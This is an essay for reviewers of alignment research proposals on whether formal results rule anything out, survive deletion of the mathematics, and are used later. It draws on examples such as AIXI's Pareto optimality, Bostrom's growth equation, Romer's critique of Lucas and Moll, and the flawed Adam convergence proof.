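A formal claim can also be empty even when every function in it is defined. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It assigns a weight, called a prior, to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one.

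That sounds like a distinction, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy has it. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Take any policy, however bad, and suppose that some rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.
2. The two policies must act differently at some point. Find a history that could occur under both, after which they choose different actions.
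3. Construct an environment that first plays out this history. If the agent then does what the bad policy would do, it gets a reward of 1 forever. If it does anything else, it gets 0 forever.
4. This environment belongs to the class, because a program for it has to store only a finite history and one action.
5. The rival earns less than the bad policy in this environment, so it doesn't do at least as well everywhere.

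Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" because it gives the bad policy more reward than its rival. The size of the gap depends on how much later rewards count. If the reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ and the policies first differ at step 3, the bad policy earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 1/4 more.

So an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal in the same sense as AIXI. The buddy environment has only finitely many states, which means much smaller classes of environments have the same problem. The proof covered deterministic policies, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extended it to all policies.

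How much Pareto optimality rules out depends on the class of environments. If the class contains a single environment, a Pareto optimal policy is the best one. Adding environments can weaken the criterion, because each is another place where a bad policy might outperform a better one. A reviewer who asked for one policy that fails the criterion might have suspected the problem.

Hutter had also proved the stronger result that AIXI earns the highest average reward across all environments, weighted by the prior. Hutter and Shane Legg used this average as a measure of intelligence. With the prior fixed, the result rules out a great deal. But the prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and nobody has found a natural one.

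Leike and Hutter exploit this freedom. They pick any computable policy and put most of the prior's weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Under this "dogmatic prior", AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Choosing the prior this way lets them bring the intelligence score of any computable policy, even "do nothing", as close as they like to the maximum. The prior plays the same role here as the free distance in the sample proposal.

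"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. Of the criteria it surveys, only one is both nontrivial and achievable in the class of all computable environments. That criterion concerns only long-run average performance, and AIXI doesn't meet it. The paper still allows that AIXI might serve as a gold standard, relative to a choice of machine.

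Formalising a claim is still useful because it lets others check whether the claim rules anything out. Hutter defined optimality precisely enough that he and Leike could later prove that every policy meets the definition, including doing nothing. Nobody could have proved this if Hutter had written only that AIXI was "unbeatable".

### Vacuous passes in hardware verification

Engineers who verify computer chips have partly automated the search for empty claims. They use model checking, in which software examines every possible run of a design to see whether it meets a specification, such as that every request is eventually granted. A design passes if it grants every request, but it also passes if no request is ever made. If a faulty connection keeps requests from arriving, the design would still pass and the engineer could miss the mistake.

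Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings. The figure comes from one laboratory's work on hardware and may not carry over to research proposals. But the engineers were checking their own designs, so researchers plausibly write vacuous statements by accident too.

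For simple specifications, the algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Check that the design meets the specification. If it fails, there is no pass to worry about.
2. Choose one part of the specification, such as "granted", and replace it with whatever makes the specification hardest to meet. Here the replacement is an event that never happens. The specification now requires an impossible event after every request, so a design can meet it only by having no requests.
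3. Run the check again. If the design still passes, the original part made no difference, and the first pass was vacuous.
4. If the design fails, the software produces a run that contains a request. Because the design met the original specification, it must grant the request in that run, so the engineer has a real example.
5. Repeat this for the other parts.

Each part needs only one replacement, the one that makes the property hardest to meet, because a design that meets that version would also meet any easier one. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the general idea as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if made stronger.

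A reviewer can do a similar check by hand. The sample proposal doesn't specify the distance d, so as long as the AI's values keep changing and never repeat, there is always a choice of d under which they approach human values, H. If the reviewer replaces H with the values of a thief, and the AI never has exactly those values, the same construction gives a distance under which it approaches the thief's values instead. The claim therefore doesn't depend on H being human values.

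Once d is defined as the share of disagreements with the panel, replacing the panel's answers does matter. If every answer is replaced with its opposite, a fall from 20 disagreements in 100 to 18 becomes a rise from 80 to 82, so an AI that was corrigible before the replacement no longer is.

Unlike the engineers, a reviewer often has a statement but no system to check it on. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that the specifications that are vacuous in every system are the ones that can be simplified without changing their meaning. This suggests that a reviewer can quickly check a statement by looking for a simpler one that allows exactly the same cases. For example, "the agent maximises some utility function over histories" allows the same behaviour as "the agent does something".

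A formal statement can also be vacuous because its conditions never arise. A theorem about an AI that knows its designers' preferences perfectly may be correct but never apply to anything. The reviewer should ask for one plausible system that meets the conditions.

Not every vacuous pass matters. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that engineers do not treat every vacuous pass they find as a problem, a milder verdict than Beer's. For instance, a chip might include a request line that one product never uses. Similarly, an applicant may include a trivially true statement to check the definitions. Such a statement does harm only if the project relies on it for something more.

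### Frameworks that are not meant to forbid outcomes

A theorist could object that some of the best formalisms would fail the exclusion test. Probability theory is compatible with any sequence of coin tosses, and the definition of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, doesn't rule out any event. These are frameworks for stating and comparing claims, and nobody offers them as predictions. Supporters of the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things persist, have defended it in much the same way.

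A reviewer shouldn't treat a bare framework as a prediction, but probability theory and Turing machines still rule some things out. Probability theory forbids certain combinations of beliefs, such as a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 40% chance that it won't. Combined with a specific model, it also makes some outcomes extremely unlikely. If a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, the probability of 100 heads in a row is about 1 in 10³⁰.

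Alan Turing used the definition of a Turing machine to prove that no such machine can work out, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Anyone who proposes to write software that does this is therefore making a false claim. Nobody could have proved that no method would work until someone had defined "method".

Turing machines and Kolmogorov's axioms for probability are both general frameworks, but we don't count that against them because we know of many specific claims that depend on them. Turing proved an impossibility result in the same paper that introduced his machines, and people had been calculating odds for centuries before Kolmogorov published his axioms. The framework in a new proposal usually has no such record, so the applicant can't defend its generality by pointing to these examples.

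The reviewer should ask for one claim, stated in the framework's terms, that could be false and that the project would help settle. The claim could be an impossibility result or a prediction that one training method will work better than another. Utility theory meets this standard once someone says what the utility is about. Hutter's framework for general agents also meets it, since Leike and Hutter used the framework to settle whether Pareto optimality distinguishes good policies from bad ones.

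An applicant at an early stage may not have a claim yet, so a reviewer can reasonably accept a question with more than one possible answer instead. If the applicant behind the sample proposal says that "distance from human values" is meant only as a framework, the reviewer could ask what they hope to learn with it. A good answer would be whether an AI that moves toward the panel on the 100 test choices also moves toward it on 100 other choices that played no part in the corrections, since it might well not. If the applicant can't offer such a question, the framework is only a vocabulary for now, and the reviewer should judge the proposal on the rest of its content.

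## Does the argument survive with the mathematics deleted?

A claim can rule out many outcomes and still not need its symbols. "Every corrected model will pass the test by June" is easy to refute, and putting it into logical notation wouldn't make it any easier. A reviewer can find out what the symbols in a proposal contribute by deleting them and seeing how much of the argument is left.

### How to run the test

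1. Write down the conclusion that the formal passages are there to support.
2. Cover those passages and restate their part of the argument in plain sentences, as if explaining it over the phone. Ordinary numbers are fine. "The quantity M at time t plus one" is not, because that is still notation, only read aloud.
3. Compare the two versions. "Always" may have become "usually", or a definite rate may have become "quickly". Check too whether someone who had only the sentences could still get from the premises to the conclusion.
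4. If something is missing, try once more to put it into words before deciding that the symbols are needed.

If the argument is still complete in prose, the formalism is decorative, or at best shorthand. If the prose version lacks a step or a quantity that better wording can't restore, the formalism is essential. Sometimes the reviewer finds no argument to restate, because the applicant used symbols in place of one.

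For example, suppose the applicant behind the sample proposal added the line "M(t) is a Lyapunov function, so the AI stays safe when it modifies itself." A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises as a system runs, and engineers use such functions to prove stability. In plain words, the line becomes "the AI's misalignment doesn't rise when people correct it, so it won't rise when the AI rewrites itself". Nothing connects the two halves, but the technical term made it look as if a known theorem did.

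The test can go wrong when a reviewer who knows the subject well fills in a missing step without noticing. A good precaution is to show the plain version to someone who hasn't read the proposal and ask whether the conclusion follows. A reviewer who can't follow the mathematics can't run the test, and their failure to restate a passage isn't evidence against the passage.

### Marshall's rules and ablation studies

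The idea goes back at least to Alfred Marshall's 1906 letter to the statistician Arthur Bowley, which Eric Rasmusen copied out in *Alfred Marshall on Mathematics in Economics*. Marshall's six rules were to use mathematics as shorthand rather than as "an engine of inquiry", keep to it until you have finished, translate the result into English, illustrate it with examples that matter in real life, burn the mathematics, and burn the English too if you can't find such examples. He added that he had often done the last.

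Marshall also urged Bowley to stop people from using mathematics wherever English would be just as short, a standard that reviewers can use. The sixth rule covers arguments that survive translation into English but have no application that anyone cares about, a flaw that deleting the mathematics would not reveal.

Machine learning researchers run a similar test, called an ablation study, in which they remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that authors often propose many changes without such a study, when only one produced the improvement. They cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the training settings. When they tuned every design with equal care, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

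The comparison suggests two refinements to the deletion test. A reviewer should delete one definition or theorem at a time, because deleting everything at once can show that the mathematics matters but not which parts matter. The reviewer should also rewrite the surrounding prose after each deletion. Otherwise the argument may seem to fail only because the missing symbols left gaps in the text, just as a neural network may fail without a component only because nobody retrained the rest of it.

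Lipton and Steinhardt warn that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. The deletion test is weaker still, because it relies on the reviewer's judgement of two pieces of text rather than a comparison of performance scores.

### Theorem 1 in plain words

Theorem 1 in the sample proposal and its proof can each be put in one plain sentence without losing anything. The theorem is that if every correction removes at least a fixed share of the misalignment, the misalignment goes to zero. The proof is that repeatedly removing, say, a tenth of what is left shrinks the remainder toward zero.

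Deleting the mathematics also makes the premise easier to see. Readers tend to skim a condition like M(t+1) ≤ c·M(t) because it looks technical. In English, it means that correcting an AI reliably works. That is the point in dispute, and the theorem gives no reason to believe it.

The restatement has to keep the word "fixed". Suppose the first correction removes a quarter of the misalignment, the next a ninth of what remains, the next a sixteenth, and so on. Every correction helps, but the misalignment never falls below half of its starting value. So "if every correction helps, the misalignment goes to zero" is false. The applicant's definition of "corrigible" requires even less, so an AI could satisfy it and stay badly misaligned forever.

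The formula would be essential if the applicant used it to plan the project. If each correction removes a tenth of the misalignment, 44 corrections remove 99% of it. If each removes only a hundredth, it takes 459. At one correction a week, that is nearly nine years, and the work plan allows for one. The phrase "a fixed share" is too vague for this calculation. But the applicant doesn't make the calculation, and couldn't without first choosing a distance.

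### Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an equation in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the relevant chapter, optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Lipton and Steinhardt object that the equation treats intelligence and optimization power as single numbers, although each term combines several different things.

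Without Bostrom's equation, the claim that remains is that a system gets smarter faster when more effort goes into it and when it is easier to improve. This loses only the exact proportion, in which doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement, and Bostrom had no measurements to support that. Unless someone can measure recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) separately, it is only effort divided by speed of improvement, and the equation is true by definition.

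The division into effort and difficulty is useful even without the mathematics. One reader in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion used it, in plain English, to look for the weak point in the case for fast growth. The reader argued that the main reasons to expect low recalcitrance (difficulty) were stocks of hardware and content that an AI could exploit at once, but these were one-off gains that seemed to have been used up already. So the case had to rest on a huge increase in effort.

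*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best defence of Bostrom. It points out that he calls the single dimension a simplifying assumption and describes the equations as "intended for illustration only". Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate intelligence explosion is likely, and that view does not depend on intelligence being a single number. This defence answers the charge that he passed off a loose idea as an exact one, but it also concedes that his main argument would survive without the equation.

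The equation does add something as an illustration, because "the smarter the system gets, the faster it improves" fits two very different futures. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, recalcitrance is constant, and intelligence I starts at 1. If effort is proportional to intelligence, we might have dI/dt = 0.1·I, with time in years. Then I = e^(0.1t), which reaches about 2.7 after ten years. If effort is instead proportional to the square of intelligence, with dI/dt = 0.1·I², then I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine, and infinity after ten.

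Bostrom gives a trajectory that reaches infinity after 18 months, and adds that its assumptions would fail as the system approached physical limits. Without the equation, a reader could not tell how this curve differs from others. So the equation is decorative in the argument that an explosion is likely, but essential for showing what different explosions would look like. It can't show which curve is more realistic.

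### Two limits that prose runs together

Romer's complaint about an economic growth model shows what a reviewer can lose by deleting the mathematics. In Lucas and Moll (2014), *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, people divide their time between producing goods and looking for others to learn from. Anyone who meets a more productive person adopts that person's productivity. Copying can't raise the highest productivity in the economy, so growth would stop once everyone had caught up. To keep it going, Lucas and Moll assume that however high a productivity level we name, some people are above it from the start.

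They expected some readers to struggle with this assumption, so they offered an alternative they argued was "observationally equivalent", in which knowledge starts out limited and new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low rate.

In plain words, Lucas and Moll argue that even if new knowledge arrives extremely rarely, the economy ends up growing at the same rate as the original economy, so nobody could tell the two apart by observing them. Romer showed that the last step fails, even though it sounds reasonable. Let β be the rate at which new knowledge arrives, and let g be the growth rate at date T. Lucas and Moll keep β fixed and let T go to infinity, and g approaches γ, the long-run growth rate in the original economy. If we instead keep T fixed and let β shrink toward zero, g approaches 0.

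The function g = γ(1 − e^(−βT)) is much simpler than their model but has the same two limits. The table gives g for γ = 2%, with T in years.

| Arrival rate β | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.01 | 1.26% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.001 | 0.19% | 1.26% | 2.00% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.19% | 1.26% |

Growth approaches 2% along every row and 0 down every column. With β = 0.001, an observer in year 100 would measure growth of about 0.19%, less than a tenth of the rate in the original economy, and could easily tell the two economies apart. Growth would not reach 1% until about year 700. Romer's *Appendix* has plots for the actual model, in which growth in year 300 falls from nearly 2% to nearly zero as β decreases.

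The plain version contains the words "extremely rarely" and "ends up" but doesn't specify how rare, how late, or which of the two to settle first. Now that Romer has done the calculation, we can put the objection in English too: if new knowledge almost never arrives, you will wait almost forever to see the growth. But the argument for equivalence sounded just as good, and it took the mathematics to show which was right. Noah Smith (2015), in *Paul Romer on mathiness*, suggests that mathematics in this part of economics is mostly an aid to storytelling, but here the story alone would have misled us.

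In their defence, Lucas and Moll define observational equivalence later in the paper as identical behaviour as time goes to infinity, and their claim is true under that definition. Romer replies that nobody can observe such a limit, because every observation happens at a finite date. I think most readers would agree that Romer has the better argument, since "observationally" normally refers to what someone could observe.

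Neither Lucas nor Moll appears to have answered the criticism in public. In *Freshwater Feedback Part 1*, Romer describes private conversations with unnamed sympathisers about a related word, "bounded". Lucas and Moll describe knowledge in the alternative economy as bounded at the start, but the bound holds only at that instant. At every later date, a few people have already drawn ideas of unlimited quality from the outside source. The sympathisers told Romer that Lucas and Moll had met their obligations because a careful reader could work this out from the mathematics. The economist Luis Garicano defended Lucas's record in an exchange that Romer reprinted in *Feynman Integrity*, but agreed that the paper should have explained the point transparently.

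A reviewer who skipped the mathematics in this paper and relied on the prose would never learn that the ceiling disappears. The reviewer therefore has to write the plain version from the formal passages, not from the applicant's description of them.

*Another mistake from Romer* (2015), a post by a blogger trained in physics, argues that the mistake was Romer's and compares the model to radioactive decay. Stable nuclei never decay and unstable nuclei always decay eventually, and nobody is troubled that these are different limits. Likewise, it says, "late" is relative to 1/β, the typical wait for new knowledge, and Lucas and Moll were interested in economies where that wait is over. The post adds that the order of the limits doesn't matter because β is always positive.

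That last claim is wrong. In the function above, growth at any fixed date approaches 0 as β shrinks, even if β stays positive. The point about 1/β is good, but it supports Romer, because if knowledge can arrive at an arbitrarily low rate, the wait can be longer than any period for which people will ever have data.

### Mathematics as a check on prose

The main objection to the deletion test is that mathematics can be worth having even when prose would do, because it exposes errors before the prose is written. Paul Krugman makes this case in *Two Cheers for Formalism* with a popular story about globalisation. In the story, investors move huge amounts of capital to low-wage countries. Workers there stay too poor to buy imports, so these countries also export far more than they import.

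The two halves can't both be true, though each is plausible. Apart from minor items, a country that buys 100 from abroad and sells 80 needs foreigners to lend or invest the other 20. A country that receives large net investment must therefore buy more than it sells. The data fitted this. When Krugman was writing, 20 of 25 emerging economies listed in *The Economist* had deficits on the current account, which records trade and income payments.

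The last paragraph shows that this argument survives without the mathematics. Krugman argues that intelligent people told the story without noticing the contradiction, while economists noticed it quickly because working with models had trained them to make the sums add up. He gives trade theory as another example, where critics had complained for decades that the theory ignored imperfect competition but, he says, produced few clear ideas until people built models. Krugman was one of those people, so he is not a neutral source on trade theory, but the accounting example doesn't depend on his word.

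Krugman also guesses that Marshall distrusted mathematics as an engine of inquiry because the technique he had invented for analysing trade implied that a large country can always gain from a small tariff, which he seems to have thought wrong or unimportant in practice. Krugman's own rule would be to publish the intuition, the mathematics and the evidence together rather than burn the mathematics, and then look for a way to do without it. Colleagues can't check or reuse a burned method. He grants that modellers can become prisoners of their assumptions, and *Thought for the day* (2018) quotes his advice that when the world seems to contradict a model, the problem lies in the model.

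Krugman is right about how research works, which limits what a reviewer can infer from the test. The formal work may have shaped the argument before the applicant wrote the proposal. When the formal work is still to come, the reviewer can ask where the applicant expects it might correct intuition. Even in the sample proposal, comparing the definition of "corrigible" with the condition in Theorem 1 shows that one doesn't imply the other, which is easy to miss when talking loosely about corrections that "work".

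By leaving the distance d unspecified, the applicant can also avoid the choices that formalism is supposed to force, and would have to make them only when trying to calculate something.

Alignment theorists have another reason to want proofs, because long prose arguments are fragile. If an argument has 20 steps and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 36%. A checked proof removes doubt about the steps but not about the premises. So a theorem that a system is safe under certain conditions is valuable if we are more confident of the conditions than we were of the system's safety. A plain summary of such a proof might keep every idea but lose the reason to believe the conclusion, and a reviewer should count that as a missing step. The conditions still need checking, since real training can depart from them in small ways, for instance by moving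 in finite steps where the theorem assumes continuous change. This defence doesn't apply to Theorem 1, because its proof just repeats a single easy step.

### What a surviving argument proves

If an argument survives without the mathematics, the applicant could have made it without the formalism, and the reviewer can judge it like any other argument in prose. It may be very good, since plenty of strong proposals contain a theorem they don't need. It may also be unsound, since restating it in prose doesn't correct false premises.

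The reviewer can ask whether the applicant would mind replacing Theorem 1 with the one-sentence version. An applicant who doesn't mind has agreed that the theorem was decorative, while one who objects has to explain what the sentence leaves out. If there is a good explanation, it belongs in the proposal.

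## Are the results used later?

In the dependence test, the reviewer traces each definition and theorem forward to see whether any claim or task relies on it. A theorem can rule out real possibilities and need every one of its symbols, and still have nothing to do with the project. A reviewer who reads the proposal one passage at a time can easily miss this, because an unused theorem looks much like a useful one.

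### How to run the test

1. Number every definition, assumption and theorem. Number the main claim and each task in the work plan too.
2. Draw an arrow from each item to whatever depends on it. A mention isn't enough. "Motivated by Theorem 2, we will interview users" earns an arrow only if the interviews would be different without Theorem 2.
3. Follow the arrows forward. An item that never leads to the main claim or a task is an unused result, however many other items it leads to.
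4. For each item that does get there, imagine that it is false, or that someone has proved the opposite. If the applicant would do the same work and draw the same conclusion, erase the arrow.

The last step is needed because an applicant can add an arrow with one sentence. The step works best on results not yet proved. A plan to find out whether something is possible looks good if the applicant would act differently depending on the answer. If the theorem is already proved, the reviewer can ask what the applicant would do if its conditions didn't hold.

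For a quicker check, the reviewer can ask, as Lipton and Steinhardt suggest, whether they would rely on an explanation. Lipton and Steinhardt think this question can reveal whether an author included a theorem to please reviewers. They also want reviewers to ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. A reviewer of proposals could ask whether they would have given a lower score without the theorem. If so, and nothing depends on the theorem, they are rewarding decoration.

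### Theorem 1 and the weekly plan

The arrows in the sample proposal are easy to list.

| Item | Depends on | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| H, A_t and d | nothing earlier | M(t) |
| M(t) | H, A_t and d | the definition of "corrigible", Theorem 1 |
| Definition of "corrigible" | M(t) | nothing |
| Theorem 1, with its constant c | M(t) | nothing |
| Work plan | nothing formal | |

Two other items depend on M(t), but nothing later depends on either of them, so M(t) is less used than it looks. The work plan doesn't use c, d or Theorem 1, and the applicant doesn't plan to measure M. The plan has people correct the model every week for a year, and that wouldn't change if corrections often made the model worse, so that Theorem 1's condition failed.

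The applicant could use the theorem, though. Suppose M is the share of 10,000 preset questions on which the AI disagrees with the human panel. It starts at 0.30, and the goal is 0.01. The proof of Theorem 1 gives M(t) ≤ cᵗ × 0.30, so t corrections are certain to meet the goal if cᵗ × 0.30 ≤ 0.01. That takes 5 corrections if c = 0.5, 16 if c = 0.8, and 67 if c = 0.95. A year of weekly corrections is guaranteed to be enough only if c is below about 0.937.

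The applicant could therefore spend the first month measuring c, then set the length of the project or look for a better way to correct the model. A month of data can't show that later corrections will work as well as early ones, so the applicant would have to keep measuring. But the theorem would now be essential, because the schedule would depend on it.

### Steinhardt's staged chains

One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples of a spurious theorem comes from Steinhardt's own work. *Learning Fast-Mixing Models for Structured Prediction* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2015) is about programs that infer complicated answers, such as the word someone meant by sliding a finger across a keyboard. Programs often do this with a Markov chain, a random walk among possible answers in which each step depends only on the current position. It is hard to tell how long the walk must run before its starting point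 no longer affects the result.

Steinhardt and Liang's solution was to restart the walk with a small probability ε at each step, from a distribution that is easy to sample. This produces a strong Doeblin chain, whose distribution is nearly independent of its starting point after roughly 1/ε steps. In a staged version, the walk goes through several phases between restarts, from crude to refined.

The paper's learning algorithm uses some of its earlier results. The 1/ε bound ensures that the walk settles quickly whatever parameters the algorithm tries, and a formula for the walk's long-run behaviour gives a way to draw the samples it learns from. The algorithm doesn't use the theorem on staged chains, which bounds how fast those chains settle.

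Steinhardt and Liang did use a staged chain in their second experiment, a search for logical formulas that fit given inputs and outputs. It ran 30% faster than a search with ordinary random restarts. But they set learning aside and measured only the time taken to find a formula, so they didn't need the theorem here either. It wouldn't have helped much, because their chain restarted about every 5,000 steps, while the bound they derived from the theorem guarantees only that it settles within about 390,000. They expected a better proof to improve the bound a great deal.

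Steinhardt later conceded that the discussion of staged chains had limited relevance to the learning algorithm but might give readers a sense of theoretical depth. That judgment is a little harsh, since the paper does use the construction, though not the theorem. A defender could also point out that the paper lists its analysis of these chains among its contributions, which would connect the theorem to a main claim. So a reviewer needs to settle what the main claim is before tracing which results support it.

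### The convergence theorem in the Adam paper

Lipton and Steinhardt's other example comes from *Adam* (2014), by Kingma and Ba, whose training method became standard. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients (the slopes of the loss) and of their squares. At each step it changes the parameters by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times a step size. Two settings below 1, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly old gradients fade from the two averages.

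The theorem is about regret, which is the total loss so far minus the total loss from the best fixed choice in hindsight. Kingma and Ba offered a proof that Adam's average regret shrinks to zero on convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and any minimum is the lowest point. They used this result in one set of experiments, shrinking the step size on a convex problem at the rate the theorem assumes. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and they acknowledged that their analysis did not apply there. They recommended default settings because these had worked on the problems they tested. The theorem therefore gave hardly any support to the claim that made the paper famous, that Adam trains neural networks well.

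The theorem was also false. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, gave a counterexample simple enough to work by hand. Adam has to choose a number x between −1 and 1. In one version, the loss is 3x on every third step and −x on the other two, which adds up to x over the three steps, so the best choice is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent gets there, because it moves 3 units left for every 2 it moves right. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam soon settles into this cycle:

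| Slope | Average of squared slopes | Move, in step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 1.05 left |
| −1 | 1.72 | 0.76 right |
| −1 | 1.07 | 0.97 right |

Adam moves 0.68 step sizes to the right in each cycle because dividing by the square root shrinks the one large slope to about the size of the others. It ends up at x = 1, the worst available choice. Kingma and Ba's proof assumed that the effective step size (the step size divided by that square root) never grows, but here it more than doubles after the large slope.

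The value β₂ = 0.1 is far from the recommended 0.999, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any settings with β₁ below √β₂, including the usual ones, Adam fails on some problem. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended this result to every setting and to relatives of Adam such as AdamW and Muon.

The fourth step of the dependence test is to ask what would change if a result were false, and here we can see what did change. Reddi and colleagues proposed a modified method, AMSGrad, whose effective step size can't grow. Its proof also had a flaw, which Tran and Le (2019) repaired in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*. Yet according to Heilman and Mohanty, Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad. They cite GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as models trained with Adam or AdamW, all with settings in the range where Reddi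 and colleagues had shown that Adam can fail.

Adam stayed in use because people could see it working. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this fits with the counterexample from Reddi and colleagues, who chose Adam's settings first and then built a problem on which those settings fail. Someone training a network already has a problem and adjusts the settings to suit it.

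Zhang and colleagues proved that, on a fixed problem, Adam gets close to a point where the loss is flat if β₂ is high enough for that problem and β₁ is below √β₂. The necessary β₂ rises as the batches of training data get smaller. They therefore advise anyone whose training is going badly to raise β₂, especially with small batches, and then try values of β₁ below √β₂. Unlike the old theorem, this one gives people training neural networks something to act on. However, experiments on language models had already suggested similar choices, so the advice might survive even if the new proof failed.

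Lipton and Steinhardt seem to be right that the Adam paper didn't need its theorem. A reviewer in 2014 could have recommended the paper for its experiments and given the theorem no credit. The false proof was later useful to other researchers. People had noticed Adam failing on some problems where large, informative gradients are rare, and Reddi and colleagues traced one cause to the step that the proof got wrong. Later papers, such as *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020), prove convergence for non-convex problems under extra assumptions.

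### What proof assistants can trace

Software can do part of the tracing. In Lean, a proof can use an earlier result only by referring to it, so the computer has a complete record of what each proof depends on. Mathematicians planning a large formal proof often draw a "blueprint", a graph that shows how its definitions and theorems depend on each other, with colours for the finished parts. In the original blueprint tool, by Patrick Massot, the author enters the dependencies by hand. A newer tool, LeanArchitect, infers them from what each statement or proof uses, according to Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages. Inferring them helps because authors can be wrong about what their proofs need.

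A disconnected part of the graph is a warning sign. *ci action overview*, the documentation for a related tool, points out that theorems with complete proofs may turn out not to follow from the project's foundational lemmas.

Lean can also warn about an assumption that a proof never uses. Suppose someone entered Theorem 1 with separate assumptions that d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. Lean would flag the last two, because the proof needs only that M(t) is never negative. Theorem 1 holds for any sequence of non-negative numbers, so it also applies to a cup of tea cooling to room temperature. The lack of a warning is less informative, because a proof may use an assumption that a better proof would avoid.

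None of these tools can show whether the work plan depends on Theorem 1. A computer can check dependence inside a proof because it is a matter of logic, but "People will correct a model every week" isn't a logical consequence of anything. To establish whether that step depends on the theorem, the applicant has to say what they would have done without it.

Applicants could still use the software to draw the graph. In *lean blueprint dependency graph* (2022), Pechersky asked about using blueprints for a scientific project that didn't involve Lean, and Massot replied that in principle this would only require removing the Lean parts. The applicant would then have to enter every arrow by hand, and the reviewer would have to decide whether each one is correct.

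### Mathematics that may be useful later

Theorists can fairly object that the dependence test favours work that produces useful results quickly. This matters most for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how an ideal one would learn and make decisions. Much of this work began before modern language models, and researchers disagree about whether it should already apply to those models.

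In a 2026 LessWrong post, *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*, IanWS complained that the field sometimes leaves its assumptions implicit and works backwards from abstractions. One commenter, who had lectured on agent foundations in Tokyo, added that theories meant to cover every agent ought to apply to ChatGPT, so we should be able to ask whether it follows one of the field's decision theories, or how it updates its beliefs. But the few papers the commenter had seen mostly just asked models how they would act in a decision problem, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency.

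Another commenter answered that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, so theory has to come first. A third commenter thought that today's models are still evidence about what kind of superintelligence we will get. The reply was that AI systems may invent successors of a different kind.

A similar argument had followed *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, 2025). Altair hopes for a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but doesn't think experiments on existing models are useful for building it. Nate Showell commented that the older work assumes an AI's way of making decisions is separate from its model of the world, is understandable to people, and approaches a theoretical ideal as the AI improves. Showell thinks language models have proved all three assumptions wrong.

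Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, gave the best example of use in that discussion. It involves Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting data by considering every program that could have produced it and giving more weight to shorter programs. Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences generated in this way without extra training, and they apparently are. Wyeth also cited a 2025 paper by Peter Bloem, in which a model got better at predicting text after it was first trained on similar sequences.

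Wyeth admits that the link to the theory is loose. The definition seems essential because it determines what sequences to generate, but the theorems don't seem to be needed. Both experiments would stand even if someone found an error in the proof that Solomonoff induction predicts well.

Some theorists would rather develop a theory first and use it later. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to learn and act when none of your hypotheses is exactly right. In an online exchange, one commenter guessed that a version able to compete with language models would keep the theory's pessimism about uncertainty but few of its theorems. The theory's main developer replied that we need a theory of agents before we can be confident about which approaches to alignment are promising. The developer's model of success was information theory, which engineers can use for its intended purpose. But a long wait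 is easier to accept when the applicant can say what the result is for. Claude Shannon presented information theory in 1948 as a theory of communication, so a reviewer at the time could have named the engineering problems it was for.

### What to offer instead of present use

Initially unused results sometimes become useful. For example, two papers led to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. But we remember the successes better than the failures, and "this may be useful one day" is true of almost any theorem. Applicants can make a stronger case by naming a later result that needs this one and explaining how. They can also describe a choice between two lines of research that the result would settle, or say what finding would make them give up.

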